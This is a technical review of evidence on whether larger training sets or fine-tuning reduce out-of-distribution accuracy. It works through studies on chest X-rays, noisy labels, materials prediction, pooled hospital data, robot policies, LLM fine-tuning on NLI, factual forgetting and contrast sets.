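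In the chest X-ray result, which looks the most alarming, the correlation is 0.86 on the whole test set but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 images, more than three quarters of the total. The negative correlation means that accuracy on the subset tends to fall as in-distribution accuracy rises, but it doesn't measure how far. These images outnumber the rest by 3.3 to 1, so if accuracy on them fell by one point, accuracy on the rest would have to rise by more than 3.3 points for overall accuracy to improve. The losses on the subset may therefore be small. They could still matter to the patients in it, among whom certain pleural conditions were more common than in the full test set.

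All the models in each comparison learned from the same data, so nobody yet knows whether training on more X-rays would lower accuracy on those 55,000 images. Measuring accuracy on those images separately as the training set grows would answer this.

### Wrong labels and nuisance features

Errors in the training labels can turn the correlation between in-distribution accuracy and accuracy under shift from positive to negative. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed this first with coloured handwritten digits, training networks of different widths until they fitted every training label, including the wrong ones. Networks with higher in-distribution accuracy were also more accurate under shift when few labels were wrong, but less accurate under shift when many were.

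They repeated the experiment on satellite images, training about 400 networks. The geographic region matched the type of object in 90% of the training images, and they corrupted labels with probability 0.5. Among networks that fitted every label, in-distribution accuracy and accuracy under shift were negatively correlated. The correlation was positive when the labels were clean, and weakly positive when the labels were noisy but training stopped before the network had memorised them. With noisy labels but no link between region and object, it was close to zero. The correlation therefore turned negative only when wrong labels, memorisation and a shortcut were all present.

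Sanyal and colleagues attribute this to nuisance features, which are details irrelevant to the task. The core features indicate the correct label, so a network can fit a wrong label only by using other details in the image. Relying on those details may do little harm until a shift changes them.

They prove a lower bound on the damage for a linear classifier. The shift changes only nuisance features, and the classifier uses k of them, with weights between τ and M in size. On average, the shift moves these features by γ in the direction that lowers the classifier's score, with random variation σ. If C is the highest score of any example that the classifier labels positive, then the shift flips a positive answer with a probability of at least

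1 − exp( −k(τγ − C/k)² / (2σ²M²) )

provided that kτγ is greater than C. Each nuisance feature moves the score a little in the wrong direction. These movements add up as k grows, while the random variations partly cancel, so a classifier that uses enough nuisance features almost always changes its answer. Suppose every weight is 1, γ and σ are both 0.25, and C is 5. The bound applies once the classifier uses more than 20 nuisance features. With 30 it guarantees that at least 81% of positive answers flip, and with 60 practically all of them do.

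Sanyal and colleagues also varied the number of training examples in a simulation with one useful feature and 299 nuisance features. ID accuracy rose as the training set grew. OOD accuracy also rose when all the labels were correct, but fell when 20% were wrong. A larger sample contains more wrong labels, and the classifier fit them by using more nuisance features and giving them larger weights.

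This is weaker evidence that more data can hurt than it seems, because the simulated shift was unusually adversarial. After training each classifier, Sanyal and colleagues moved every nuisance feature it used by 0.25 against the sign of that feature's weight, so classifiers that used more nuisance features faced a more damaging shift. A change of hospital or camera doesn't depend on what a model has memorised.

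The negative relation between ID and OOD accuracy held only when the shift was within about 45 degrees of the direction opposite the classifier's weights. The correlation became more positive as this angle grew. In 299 dimensions, a random direction is usually within 7 degrees of perpendicular to the weights. Memorising chance patterns is therefore unlikely to reduce accuracy this much under a natural shift, unless a shortcut such as geographic region aligns the model's errors with the shift.

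### Larger training sets in materials science

The strongest evidence that larger samples can do harm comes from chemistry. In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict a material's formation energy, the energy change when it forms from its elements. In a leave-one-element-out test, they trained on all the materials without a given element, such as fluorine, and tested on the materials containing it. They ran more than 700 tests like this on three databases, leaving out elements, rows and columns of the periodic table, or types of crystal symmetry.

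Most of these shifts were easy, as measured by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that always guesses the average. On a database of 146,000 materials, ALIGNN, a neural network that represents a crystal as a graph of atoms, scored above 0.95 for 85% of the left-out elements. XGBoost, a much simpler model built from decision trees, did so for 68%. Both models represent each element by properties such as electronegativity, so they can relate an unfamiliar element to familiar ones. Even with about 1,200 structures made from six neighbouring metals, chromium to copper, XGBoost scored between 0.87 and 0.93 on the left-out metal, close to its in-distribution score of 0.93.

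The clearest exceptions were hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen. Li and colleagues trained ALIGNN on random samples of different sizes, drawn from the materials without the left-out element, and measured its mean absolute error. ID error fell steadily as the samples grew, but the OOD results differed by task.

| Materials left out of training | Database | What happened to OOD error as the training set grew |
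|---|---|---|
| Those with fluorine | Materials Project | Rose between 100 and 100,000 examples |
| Those with hydrogen | Materials Project | Fell, then rose |
| Those with hydrogen | OQMD | Rose about fivefold between 10,000 and 1 million examples |
| Those with five or more elements | Materials Project | Fell throughout |

A test's difficulty depended on whether the left-out materials resembled the training data in the model's internal representation. Of the materials with five or more elements, 92% lay in regions that the training data covered well. When Li and colleagues left oxygen out of JARVIS, the smallest of the three databases, 87% of the oxygen compounds lay outside such regions. R² was close to 0 for those compounds and above 0.9 for some of the other oxygen compounds. More data improved predictions inside the covered regions but helped little or made them worse outside.

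This differs somewhat from the reversed shortcut in the Gaussian model, where more data hurts only when the shortcut misleads strongly enough to outweigh the core features. R² was negative for hydrogen and fluorine, meaning that the models did worse than always guessing the average energy of those compounds. But a constant error alone can make R² negative, and much of the error was constant. When ALIGNN was trained on 1% of the hydrogen-free materials in OQMD, its errors on hydrogen compounds centred on zero. When it was trained on all of them, it consistently overestimated the energies, and its errors spread more widely.

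ALIGNN still ranked the materials fairly well, with a correlation between predicted and true energies of about 0.7 for hydrogen compounds and 0.9 for oxygen compounds. A simple correction fitted to a few labelled hydrogen compounds might therefore remove much of the error. A chemist searching for stable materials would probably care more about whether the ranking also worsens with more data than about the fivefold rise in error.

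### Larger training sets and longer training

Li and colleagues also plotted error against training time on a fixed training set. When they trained XGBoost on materials without fluorine, its error on fluorine compounds fell for the first 20 rounds and then rose, while its ID error kept falling. Across the hard tests, OOD error generally levelled off or rose after about 20 rounds or epochs. These curves resemble the ones for training-set size, but they show the effect of longer training rather than more data.

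The size curves may also mix the effect of more examples with the effect of more parameter updates. Li and colleagues describe training ALIGNN for 25 epochs. If they did so at every size, larger samples also brought more updates, which could account for part of the fivefold increase. This explanation would not work for models built from a fixed number of decision trees, which are among the other models for which they report similar curves. Repeating the ALIGNN experiment with a fixed number of updates would show how much of the harm comes from the extra examples.

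Few other experiments on dataset size end with a clear fall in accuracy under shift. The exceptions include some neural networks for tabular data and Hu and colleagues' small network when trained on green or blue digits.

### Adding a second hospital

Compton and colleagues found that adding a second hospital's chest X-rays to the training data lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 comparisons, or 43%. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy on any of four groups, which here were the patients with and without the condition at each of the two hospitals. For each of nine diagnostic labels, the researchers started with each of four large X-ray collections in turn and added each of the other three. They traced the harm from pooling to a shortcut based on scanner and hospital artefacts.

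Pneumonia is one example of how the shortcut arises. It appears in 6.8% of the X-rays in one collection, MIMIC, and 1.3% of those in another, NIH. Within either collection, knowing the hospital doesn't help predict who has pneumonia. When the two are pooled, an X-ray from MIMIC is about five times as likely to show pneumonia as one from NIH, so a model can predict better by recognising where the image came from. The source is easy to recognise. A network that saw only an 8-by-8-pixel square from the centre of each X-ray could tell MIMIC and a third collection, CheXpert, from NIH and a fourth collection with 99.6% accuracy.

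Compton and colleagues checked whether the models behaved as if they used this shortcut. In 37 of the 47 harmful cases, accuracy rose for patients whose diagnosis could be guessed correctly from their hospital and fell for the others.

Differences in disease rates between hospitals may also have contributed. The median worst-group accuracy was only 16% for pneumonia and 36% for cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, so many models were probably missing most of the sick patients in some group. Adding a hospital where a disease is rarer could make a model less likely to diagnose it anywhere, even if the model ignored the scanner. This would fit the paper's finding that, for most diseases, adding a hospital did more damage when it had a lower rate of the disease.

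One of their checks isolates the effect of more data from the same distribution. They cut each pooled dataset at random to the size of the original hospital's dataset, which kept the mixture of hospitals the same. Worst-group accuracy fell in 51% of comparisons after this cut, versus 43% with all the pooled data. More examples from the same mixture therefore seem to have helped somewhat, even though that mixture contained the shortcut.

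Compton and colleagues also tried balancing, which means discarding patients, usually healthy ones, from the hospital with the lower disease rate until the two rates match. In the 47 harmful cases, balancing improved on ordinary pooling 45 times, but it beat training on one hospital in only 33 of those. In the 61 cases where pooling had helped, balancing made the result worse 26 times, probably because it threw data away. When they held dataset size fixed, balancing hurt in 16% of all comparisons instead of 27%. It helped most when the two hospitals' disease rates were furthest apart.

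### Choosing which hospital to add

Shen and colleagues asked whether one could predict which hospitals' records would help when added to the training data. They took 1,500 patient records from each of the 12 largest intensive-care hospitals in their data and trained models to predict deaths. They scored the models by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. Adding records from hospital 443 raised AUC at hospital 243 by 0.08 and lowered it at hospital 420 by 0.01.

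To measure how different two hospitals were, they trained a simple classifier to tell their records apart. The more confidently it told them apart, the worse a model trained at one hospital tended to do at the other, although the correlation was only −0.30. Differences in the patients' age, sex and race did not significantly predict the drop in performance. They then used the classifier-based measure to choose three additional hospitals for hospital 199.

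| Training data for hospital 199 | AUC |
|---|---|
| Its own records only | 0.842 |
| Plus the three most similar hospitals | 0.855 |
| Plus a mixture from all the other hospitals | 0.842 |
| Plus the three least similar hospitals | 0.826 |

We would expect this order if similarity matters, but the differences are small. Each test set had 400 patients, and 5–10% of patients died at most of the hospitals, so a typical test set included only 20 to 40 deaths. Even after averaging over repeated runs, changes of 0.01 or 0.02 could easily be due to chance. The results also depended on the type of model. For hospital 443, adding the three least similar hospitals slightly improved a recurrent neural network.

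### Robot data from separate laboratories

The pooling problem is extreme in large robot datasets, because they combine many small collections, each with its own cameras, rooms and tasks. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, tested three models trained on Open X-Embodiment, which contains over a million recorded robot episodes. They placed the models in a simulated scene resembling one of the dataset's collections and told them to put a spoon on a towel. All three tried to pick up a Coke can, a task from a different collection.

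Xing and colleagues explain this with a measure of how much an irrelevant factor, such as the camera's viewpoint, reveals about the task. Suppose two collections of equal size share no viewpoints and no tasks, and that viewpoint and task are independent within each. On a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (each determines the other), the link between them in the pooled data is

4 / (C + 4)

where C adds up the variety of viewpoints and tasks within the two collections, measured as entropy in bits. If each collection has one viewpoint and one task, C is 0 and the link is 1. If each has four equally common viewpoints and four equally common tasks, C is 8 and the link falls to one third. More variety dilutes the link but can't remove it, because the viewpoint still reveals which collection an episode came from. Removing it requires collections that overlap.

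They tested this on a real robot arm by fine-tuning a model called π₀ on two tasks, each filmed from a different viewpoint. When they swapped the viewpoints, the model succeeded only 20% of the time and often carried out the wrong task. They then added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both viewpoints. Success on the original tasks with swapped viewpoints rose to 75%, and the model stopped carrying out the wrong task. When they instead generated artificial images of each scene from the other viewpoint, success rose to 55%.

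More varied training data can also reduce success under shift. In a simulation, Xing and colleagues increased the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own viewpoint. This created a separate shortcut for every task, and success under shift fell to zero.

They conclude that adding more data with the same fragmented structure can be harmful. But their experiments changed the mixture of viewpoints and tasks, and did not test whether adding more episodes from an unchanged mixture would do harm. Their formula doesn't include the number of episodes, so it implies that adding such episodes would not change the strength of the link between viewpoint and task.

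## Does fine-tuning a pretrained model on more examples cost it robustness?

Fine-tuning can lower a pretrained model's accuracy on shifted data, in one case by about eleven points. But that case compares a model with no fine-tuning to the same model fine-tuned on thousands of examples. The few experiments that compare several training-set sizes give mixed results. Where accuracy declines, the drop is mostly limited to particular tests or also appears on in-distribution data.

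Imperfect training data could do more harm to a pretrained model than to a network that starts from random weights, because the pretrained model may already be able to do the task. For example, GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from 2024, labels 85% of SNLI's test pairs correctly when its prompt contains three worked examples. It learned to judge entailment from many kinds of text, so its rule probably also works on sentences outside SNLI.

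Fine-tuning on SNLI could then do harm in two ways. It could replace the general rule with patterns that work only on SNLI. Liu and colleagues give the example of the word "cat", which is associated with the contradiction label in SNLI. A model can learn this association only if it sees enough SNLI pairs. Fine-tuning could also damage knowledge the model needs elsewhere, which researchers call forgetting.

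### Effective robustness can fall while accuracy rises

Most early evidence that fine-tuning on more examples reduces robustness concerns effective robustness, which is OOD performance above what a model's ID score predicts. In 2022, Awadalla and colleagues tested over 350 question-answering models on SQuAD and 15 other datasets. Models given only a prompt did better on the other datasets than fine-tuned models with the same SQuAD score. The effective robustness of GPT-type models fell as the number of fine-tuning examples rose from 16 to 1,024.

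Training on few examples was not enough to make a model robust. Models given a new output layer that marks where the answer lies in the passage followed the same trend as fully fine-tuned models, even when they had seen few examples. The models above the trend were those that kept producing answers as text, as they had in pretraining, and their advantage seems to depend on keeping that way of answering.

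The best fully fine-tuned model roughly matched the best prompted model on shifted data and beat it by more than 10 points on SQuAD.

Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, measured image classifiers after every epoch of training. Pretrained models rose above the usual line partway through fine-tuning and generally fell back towards it by the end, even as their ID and OOD accuracy both kept rising. Models that started from random weights never rose far above the line.

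On the fitted line for CIFAR-10 and its re-collected version, CIFAR-10.1, a model with 92% ID accuracy should have about 83% OOD accuracy, and a model with 97% ID accuracy should have about 92%. Suppose a pretrained model went from 92% ID and 86% OOD accuracy to 97% and 92% during fine-tuning. Its effective robustness, measured as its OOD accuracy above the line, would fall from about 3 points to about zero, but its OOD accuracy would rise by 6 points. The final checkpoint would therefore be the better choice for use on the shifted images.

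By the end of fine-tuning, though, the best pretrained model's pattern of errors resembled that of the ordinary models in the comparison. At its peak effective robustness, it had correctly classified 10% of the ImageNet pictures that all of them got wrong.

Vision transformers show a similar rise in raw accuracy. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned them on one of the six domains in an image collection and tested them on the others as training went on. OOD accuracy closely followed ID accuracy, but resistance to deliberate pixel attacks peaked and then declined. On the object-recognition dataset Caltech-256, for example, accuracy on attacked images fell from about 25% to about 10%. Li and colleagues, like Andreassen and colleagues, lengthened training on a fixed set of images, so neither experiment tests the effect of adding examples.

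Liu and colleagues varied the number of training examples in NLI, sentiment analysis and question answering. They also tuned the training settings separately for each sample size, which few other experiments do. They asked whether a model that needs fewer examples to reach a given ID accuracy also has higher OOD accuracy when it reaches that ID accuracy.

Models that needed fewer fine-tuning examples were sometimes more robust, depending on the task and on why they needed fewer. Phrasing the task as a natural-language prompt made BERT more robust and reduced the examples it needed when examples were scarce, but the benefit had gone by about 1,000 examples in natural language inference (NLI) and 130 in sentiment analysis. Larger BERT models needed fewer examples on every task but were more robust on average only in sentiment analysis. Even there, larger models trained on single sentences from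 film reviews gained accuracy on similar sentences but not on full-length reviews. Seeing fewer examples did not guarantee robustness, since models with no fine-tuning did no better than the trend for prompt-tuned ones.

### GPT-4o-mini and Gemini after 10,000 examples

Raw OOD accuracy also fell in an experiment by Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues (2025), reported in *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI*. They fine-tuned commercial language models on 10,000 SNLI pairs and tested them on 11 other NLI test sets. They call six of these sets challenging, including three rounds of Adversarial NLI, and the other five standard.

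| Model | Fine-tuning examples | SNLI (ID) | Harder OOD sets | Standard OOD sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | None | 85.0% | 64.8% | 83.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10,000 | 92.5% | 59.6% | 79.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | None | 82.4% | 76.9% | 79.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 10,000 | 92.6% | 65.9% | 81.4% |

Both models improved on SNLI and got worse on the harder sets. On the standard sets, GPT-4o-mini got worse and Gemini improved. Two data points are too few to show whether 20,000 examples would do more damage than 10,000, but Stacey and colleagues report results for GPT-4o-mini at two more sizes in an appendix. The last column below leaves out SciTail, a set based on science exam questions, for reasons that are clear from the table.

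| Fine-tuning examples | SNLI (ID) | Harder OOD sets | Standard OOD sets | Standard sets without SciTail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 64.8% | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| 5,000 | 92.2% | 59.7% | 81.0% | 82.1% |
| 10,000 | 92.5% | 59.6% | 79.6% | 81.4% |
| 20,000 | 92.8% | 59.6% | 79.2% | 81.6% |

On the harder sets, all of the loss occurred within the first 5,000 examples, and using four times as much data changed the average by only 0.1 points. Accuracy on the standard sets kept falling after that, but almost four-fifths of that further drop came from SciTail, where accuracy fell from 76.5% to 69.7%. Individual runs on SciTail varied by several points, but each figure is an average of five runs, so a drop of nearly 7 points is probably real.

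Average accuracy on the harder sets changed little with more SNLI data, but the effect varied by set. Between 5,000 and 20,000 examples, accuracy fell by 2 points on WANLI, whose pairs were created by people and a language model working together, and rose by almost 3 on COPA-NLI, which covers causes and effects. The small average change fits the weak prediction of the spurious-correlation account better than the strong one.

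### What else changed when the models were fine-tuned

The drop between the untuned model and 5,000 examples is harder to interpret because the models also differed in whether they were set up to reason before answering. Stacey and colleagues gave the untuned models three examples with written reasoning in their prompt, but did not train the fine-tuned models to reason first. Some of the loss may come from skipping that step. For example, one Adversarial NLI item gives a film director's birthday as 23 May and asks whether it follows that the director was born in the winter, which is easier to get right if one first works out the season.

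Changing only the prompt can change out-of-distribution accuracy while barely affecting in-distribution accuracy. *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* tested models fine-tuned on three-step problems. Putting two worked examples in the prompt instead of none raised accuracy on seven-step problems from 83% to 91%, while accuracy on three-step problems stayed at 99%.

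Stacey and colleagues' own mathematics experiment also suggests that written reasoning matters. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on 10,000 problems, again without written working, and its average on seven other mathematics sets rose from 15.9% to 19.1%. Nearly all of that gain came from one set. Before fine-tuning, the model scored only 23% on MATH500, a set of competition problems, so it was probably answering without written working then too. If so, fine-tuning had no average OOD cost in this comparison, where the style of answering stayed the same.

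Stacey and colleagues fine-tuned the two commercial models with each provider's default settings, which meant two passes over the data for GPT-4o-mini and 13 for Gemini. Gemini's larger drop in performance on the harder sets could therefore be due to the extra passes as well as any difference between the models.

The definition of "harder" exaggerates part of the result. Stacey and colleagues counted a set as challenging if GPT-4o-mini scored below 70% on it after fine-tuning, which tends to select sets where fine-tuning lowered the score. The first round of Adversarial NLI qualifies only because the model's score there fell from 77% to 66%. With that round in the standard group, GPT-4o-mini no longer loses more on the harder sets (4.0 points) than on the standard ones (4.7 points). The contrast remains for Gemini, which loses 11.7 points on the harder sets and gains 0.7 on the standard ones.

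Two of the harder sets account for about two-thirds of Gemini's loss on them. Its score fell from 92% to 76% on COPA-NLI and from 85% to 59% on a set of implied entailments. In one implied entailment, neighbours whisper as a woman adds litter to her overgrown lawn, and the hypothesis is that they dislike how she neglects the property. The official label is entailment, but someone with a stricter standard for entailment could reasonably call it neutral. Gemini may have learned a stricter standard from SNLI without becoming worse at understanding the sentences. GPT-4o-mini's score on the implied entailments stayed around 61%, so it may have been stricter than Gemini before fine-tuning.

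The paper also compares the commercial models with DeBERTa-large, an older language model. DeBERTa-large scored 48% on the harder sets after training on all of SNLI's roughly 550,000 examples, while the commercial models scored between 59% and 66% after training on less than 2% as many. But the commercial models are also much larger and had far more pretraining, so the comparison can't show whether fine-tuning on fewer examples made them more robust.

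### Which examples matter more than how many

With the number of training examples fixed at 10,000, the choice of dataset made a large difference. SNLI's sentences come from image captions, while MNLI's training pairs cover five kinds of text. The OOD tests in both experiments were FEVER (a fact-checking set), SciTail, and INLI without its implied entailments. On these three sets, GPT-4o-mini averaged 81.8% before fine-tuning, 74.7% after training on SNLI, and 81.6% after training on MNLI.

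Training on more varied data therefore avoided nearly all of the loss on these standard sets. It did not help on the harder sets, where the MNLI-trained model scored 56.8%, almost 3 points below the SNLI-trained one. The loss of written reasoning might explain why accuracy on the harder sets fell after training on either dataset.

Stacey and colleagues also tried changing which SNLI pairs they fine-tuned on. They took a model already fine-tuned on 10,000 pairs, ran it on another 10,000, and picked 1,500 pairs on which its predicted probabilities were most evenly spread across the three labels. They then replaced 1,500 randomly chosen pairs in the original set with these and fine-tuned a fresh model on the modified set.

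Over five runs, this method raised accuracy on the harder sets by 1.45 points, which could have been chance. Over 20 runs, the gain was 0.9 points and statistically significant, though most of it came from COPA-NLI. Accuracy on the standard sets stayed about the same. The method recovered less than a fifth of the accuracy GPT-4o-mini lost on the harder sets, but it helped more on those sets than doubling the data did.

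Uncertain examples are also more often mislabeled. One of the researchers checked 50 of the selected pairs and disagreed with the label on 24% of them, compared with 4% in ordinary SNLI data. Swapping in 1,500 uncertain pairs gave higher scores on the harder sets than swapping in two or three times as many.

### When the model cannot yet do the task

Each example can improve a pretrained model much more when the model starts out near chance. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OPT and OLMo2 models on 32, 64 or 128 NLI examples. They removed pairs labelled neutral, so guessing would score 50%. The table shows results for the largest OLMo2 model after training on SNLI, averaged over three runs.

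| Test set | 32 examples | 64 examples | 128 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (ID) | 67.7% | 92.7% | 98.0% |
| MNLI | 59.0% | 72.1% | 84.1% |
| HANS | 52.6% | 60.7% | 66.7% |
| Adversarial NLI | 52.9% | 57.7% | 65.4% |
| PAWS | 57.0% | 61.7% | 69.6% |
| SciTail | 61.5% | 61.0% | 60.7% |

More examples raised accuracy on all of these sets except SciTail, where it hardly changed. The sets that improved include HANS and PAWS, the challenge sets that target word-overlap shortcuts. Other models did less well. The largest OPT model's score on HANS rose from 53% to 65% and then fell to 59%, and its score on PAWS stayed close to chance.

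These results may be consistent with those for GPT-4o-mini. With 32 examples, OLMo2 was still learning the task, and most of what it learned from the next 96 carried over to other datasets. GPT-4o-mini could already do the task from a prompt, so it had less to learn from SNLI that would help on other datasets. No experiment has yet run all of these tests on a single model while increasing its training data from a handful of examples to tens of thousands. Such an experiment would show where the gains stop.

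Boglioni and colleagues mainly studied whether good performance on one OOD set predicts good performance on another. They measured a form of effective robustness at each fine-tuning checkpoint, using an expected OOD accuracy fitted to each model's own fine-tuning runs.

Checkpoints that did unexpectedly well on HANS showed no general tendency to do unexpectedly well on PAWS, which they should if robustness were a single general property. Results on the same two test sets could rise and fall together in one model and move in opposite directions in another. A learning curve on one OOD test is therefore a poor guide to how more data affects robustness to other shifts.

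### Factual questions after 240 examples

The sharpest decline with more fine-tuning data comes from a task in which models can learn very little from the examples. In *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained five LLaMA models to answer factual questions from memory. The training questions covered ten topics about places. The ID test used other questions on the same topics, and the OOD test covered 14 different topics. Ye and colleagues report that accuracy peaked at 240 examples, and that models trained on 1,920 scored up to 14 points lower.

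They also sorted the training facts by how often the pretrained model could already complete them correctly. The LLaMA-3-8B figures below come from a later part of the study.

| How often the model already got the training facts right | ID, 240 examples | ID, 1,920 examples | OOD, 240 examples | OOD, 1,920 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 55.3% | 45.0% | 52.4% | 49.4% |
| Up to 25% of the time | 58.0% | 52.4% | 51.7% | 52.4% |
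| 25–50% | 59.3% | 58.8% | 55.4% | 54.0% |
| 50–75% | 59.1% | 57.7% | 55.2% | 53.8% |
| Over 75% | 54.0% | 55.2% | 50.7% | 51.7% |

Training on unfamiliar facts lowered scores the most. The drop was also larger in distribution (10 points) than out of distribution (3 points). With the most familiar facts, both scores rose by about a point, so 240 examples was not always best for this model.

The nature of the task explains the decline better than a shortcut that fails under shift, which can't account for a larger decline on the ID test. Learning where one town is doesn't reveal where another is, so the model has to answer the test questions from what it learned in pretraining. Fine-tuning can teach it how to present its answers, and a few hundred examples seem to be enough for that. Further training can then disturb what it knows without adding much that helps on the test.

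To measure this disturbance, Ye and colleagues compared the fine-tuned and pretrained models' probabilities for the first token of an answer. They took the fine-tuned model's ten most likely tokens, rescaled each model's probabilities to sum to 1, and calculated

divergence = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / p′ᵢ)

where pᵢ is the fine-tuned model's probability for token i and p′ᵢ is the pretrained model's. The divergence is zero if fine-tuning left these probabilities unchanged. As the training set grew, it first fell and then rose, most steeply for unfamiliar facts. When it rose, accuracy on facts that the pretrained model had known well tended to fall.

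They then reset the weights that had changed most to their pretrained values. In the model trained on 1,920 unfamiliar facts, resetting 20% of the weights undid over 90% of the total change. ID accuracy rose from 45.0% to 54.8% and OOD accuracy from 49.4% to 54.5%. Accuracy on the training questions also improved, which means many of the changes did not help the model fit even its own training data. When 60% of the weights were reset, the model could answer almost no questions.

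This is good evidence of forgetting, but it doesn't separate the effect of more examples from the effect of more training. Each model made one pass over its data in batches of eight, so training on 240 examples took 30 updates and training on 1,920 took 240 updates. Repeating the 240 examples eight times would show whether the extra facts or the extra updates caused the forgetting.

### Reward models, safety classifiers and other recent cases

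Several 2026 studies found that ID gains from fine-tuning can be a poor guide to OOD performance. *Baszta* (2026), which describes a classifier that flags harmful text in Polish, reports two changes to the classifier's training, one to how much errors in each category counted and one to how the model summarised a text. Both changes raised the validation score and lowered the OOD score, so choosing the version with the best validation score would have meant choosing the worst one for unfamiliar text. However, both were changes to the training method and not to the number of examples, so they don't test whether fine-tuning on more examples reduces robustness.

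In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026), all 14 fine-tuned models predicted people's choices in familiar psychology experiments better than the best untuned model did, but only three did so in unfamiliar experiments. The other 11 may still have improved on unfamiliar experiments, because they weren't compared with their own untuned versions. *Small LLMs for Medical NLP* (2026) compared models before and after fine-tuning on Italian medical text. Their results improved on six unfamiliar datasets, though by considerably less than on familiar ones.

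*Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks* (2026) varied the size of the fine-tuning set from about 7,500 to 90,000 programming examples. For four of six models, doubling the set from 30,000 to 60,000 examples cut the loss of accuracy on altered prompts by about 25–35%. The improvement may not come from the amount of data alone, because 60% of the examples in every set contained alterations, and a larger set therefore included more of the kind of shift in the test.

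Reward models, which score responses according to which ones people prefer, are a particularly important case because developers use them to train chatbots. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained strong models on preference labels from weaker ones, then tested them on other preference datasets. The strong models often did well in distribution but poorly on the other datasets.

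Le and colleagues suspected that fine-tuning moved the strong model's internal features away from generally useful ones. They added a penalty for this movement:

total loss = preference loss + λ · distance from the pretrained features

The distance is between the model's internal activations on each response and those of a frozen copy from before fine-tuning, and λ sets the penalty's strength. In one case, the penalty raised the strong model's OOD advantage over its weaker teacher from 0.6 to 4.4 points. It gave the best result, or tied for best, in 41 of 60 comparisons, but some models still did worse than their teachers on unfamiliar preferences. The labels always came from a weaker model, so copying its mistakes may also have contributed to the poor transfer.

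### Forgetting or shortcuts?

The success of this penalty doesn't show whether forgetting or shortcut learning causes the loss of robustness, because keeping a model close to its pretrained features limits both.

Andreassen and colleagues ran a test that better separates forgetting from the loss of robustness. When they fine-tuned an ImageNet classifier on CIFAR-10, its ImageNet accuracy fell from 69% to 39%. Mixing ImageNet images into the fine-tuning data kept that accuracy at 63%, but effective robustness on the shifted CIFAR-10 test was no better than without them. Preventing most of the forgetting did not preserve the robustness, at least for this fairly small network and mild shift.

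Forgetting can also leave OOD accuracy on the trained task intact. *TurtleAI* (2026) fine-tuned models to write programs that reproduce pictures. Two fine-tuned models did worse on ordinary coding benchmarks, which is a clear case of forgetting. On hand-drawn versions of the pictures, the smaller one improved noticeably and the larger one changed little.

GPT-4o-mini's losses on the standard NLI sets seem to come from habits specific to SNLI more than from general forgetting. Equal numbers of SNLI and MNLI examples meant about the same amount of training, yet only SNLI caused a substantial loss on the three shared sets. But this evidence is indirect. Ye and colleagues found that the amount of forgetting also depends on what the examples contain, and nobody has identified the habits. They might be shortcuts, such as the one about "cat", or SNLI's conventions about what counts as entailment.

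One could test for shortcuts by training a model on SNLI hypotheses without their premises, then splitting each OOD set into pairs this model labels correctly and pairs it gets wrong. If SNLI's shortcuts caused the losses, GPT-4o-mini should have lost accuracy mainly on the pairs the hypothesis-only model gets wrong. If forgetting caused them, there would be no particular reason to expect the losses to be concentrated in those pairs.

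## What happens on contrast sets and adversarially constructed benchmarks?

Models usually score lower on contrast sets and adversarially constructed benchmarks than on ordinary tests. A low score doesn't show whether more ordinary training data would raise it, and few experiments have measured that. In the closest experiments, as in-distribution accuracy rises, accuracy rises steadily on one adversarial test, rises slowly and then quickly on another, falls and then rises on a third, and falls throughout on a fourth. The make-up of the tests probably explains some of these differences.

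Researchers mean different things when they call such tests exceptions. Miller and colleagues exclude attacks that make tiny changes to pixels from the usual straight line between ID and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy, because ordinary training gives models almost no resistance to them. For contrast sets, the reported exception is that a model does well on the ordinary test but scores low on the contrast set, which does not establish a trend. Nie and colleagues, who built Adversarial NLI, go further and argue that training on more "normal NLI" data would not make a model robust to their examples.

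### Editing test items

Gardner and colleagues proposed that the people who build a dataset should also make its contrast set by editing some of the test items. One item pairs two photographs with a true sentence saying that two similar chow dogs are face to face in one of them. The editors changed "two" to "three", changed "dogs" to "cats", or replaced a photograph, and each change made the sentence false. They didn't look at a model's answers while editing, so the edits don't target any particular model's mistakes.

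"Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets" introduces contrast sets for ten datasets and tests a leading model of the time on each. Besides the usual score, it reports contrast consistency, the share of sets in which the model gets the original item and all its edited versions right. The scores below are accuracies for five of the datasets and similar measures for the rest.

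| Dataset | Task | Original items | Edited items | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PERSPECTRUM | Is an argument for or against a claim? | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| IMDb | Is a film review positive? | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| MATRES | Which event came first? | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 |
| BoolQ | Yes/no questions about a passage | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| Quoref | Who or what does a passage refer to? | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 |
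| ROPES | Applying a passage to a new situation | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 |
| NLVR2 | Is a sentence true of two images? | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| UD English | Which word does a phrase modify? | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |
| MC-TACO | Common sense about time | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |
| DROP | Reading with counting and arithmetic | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |

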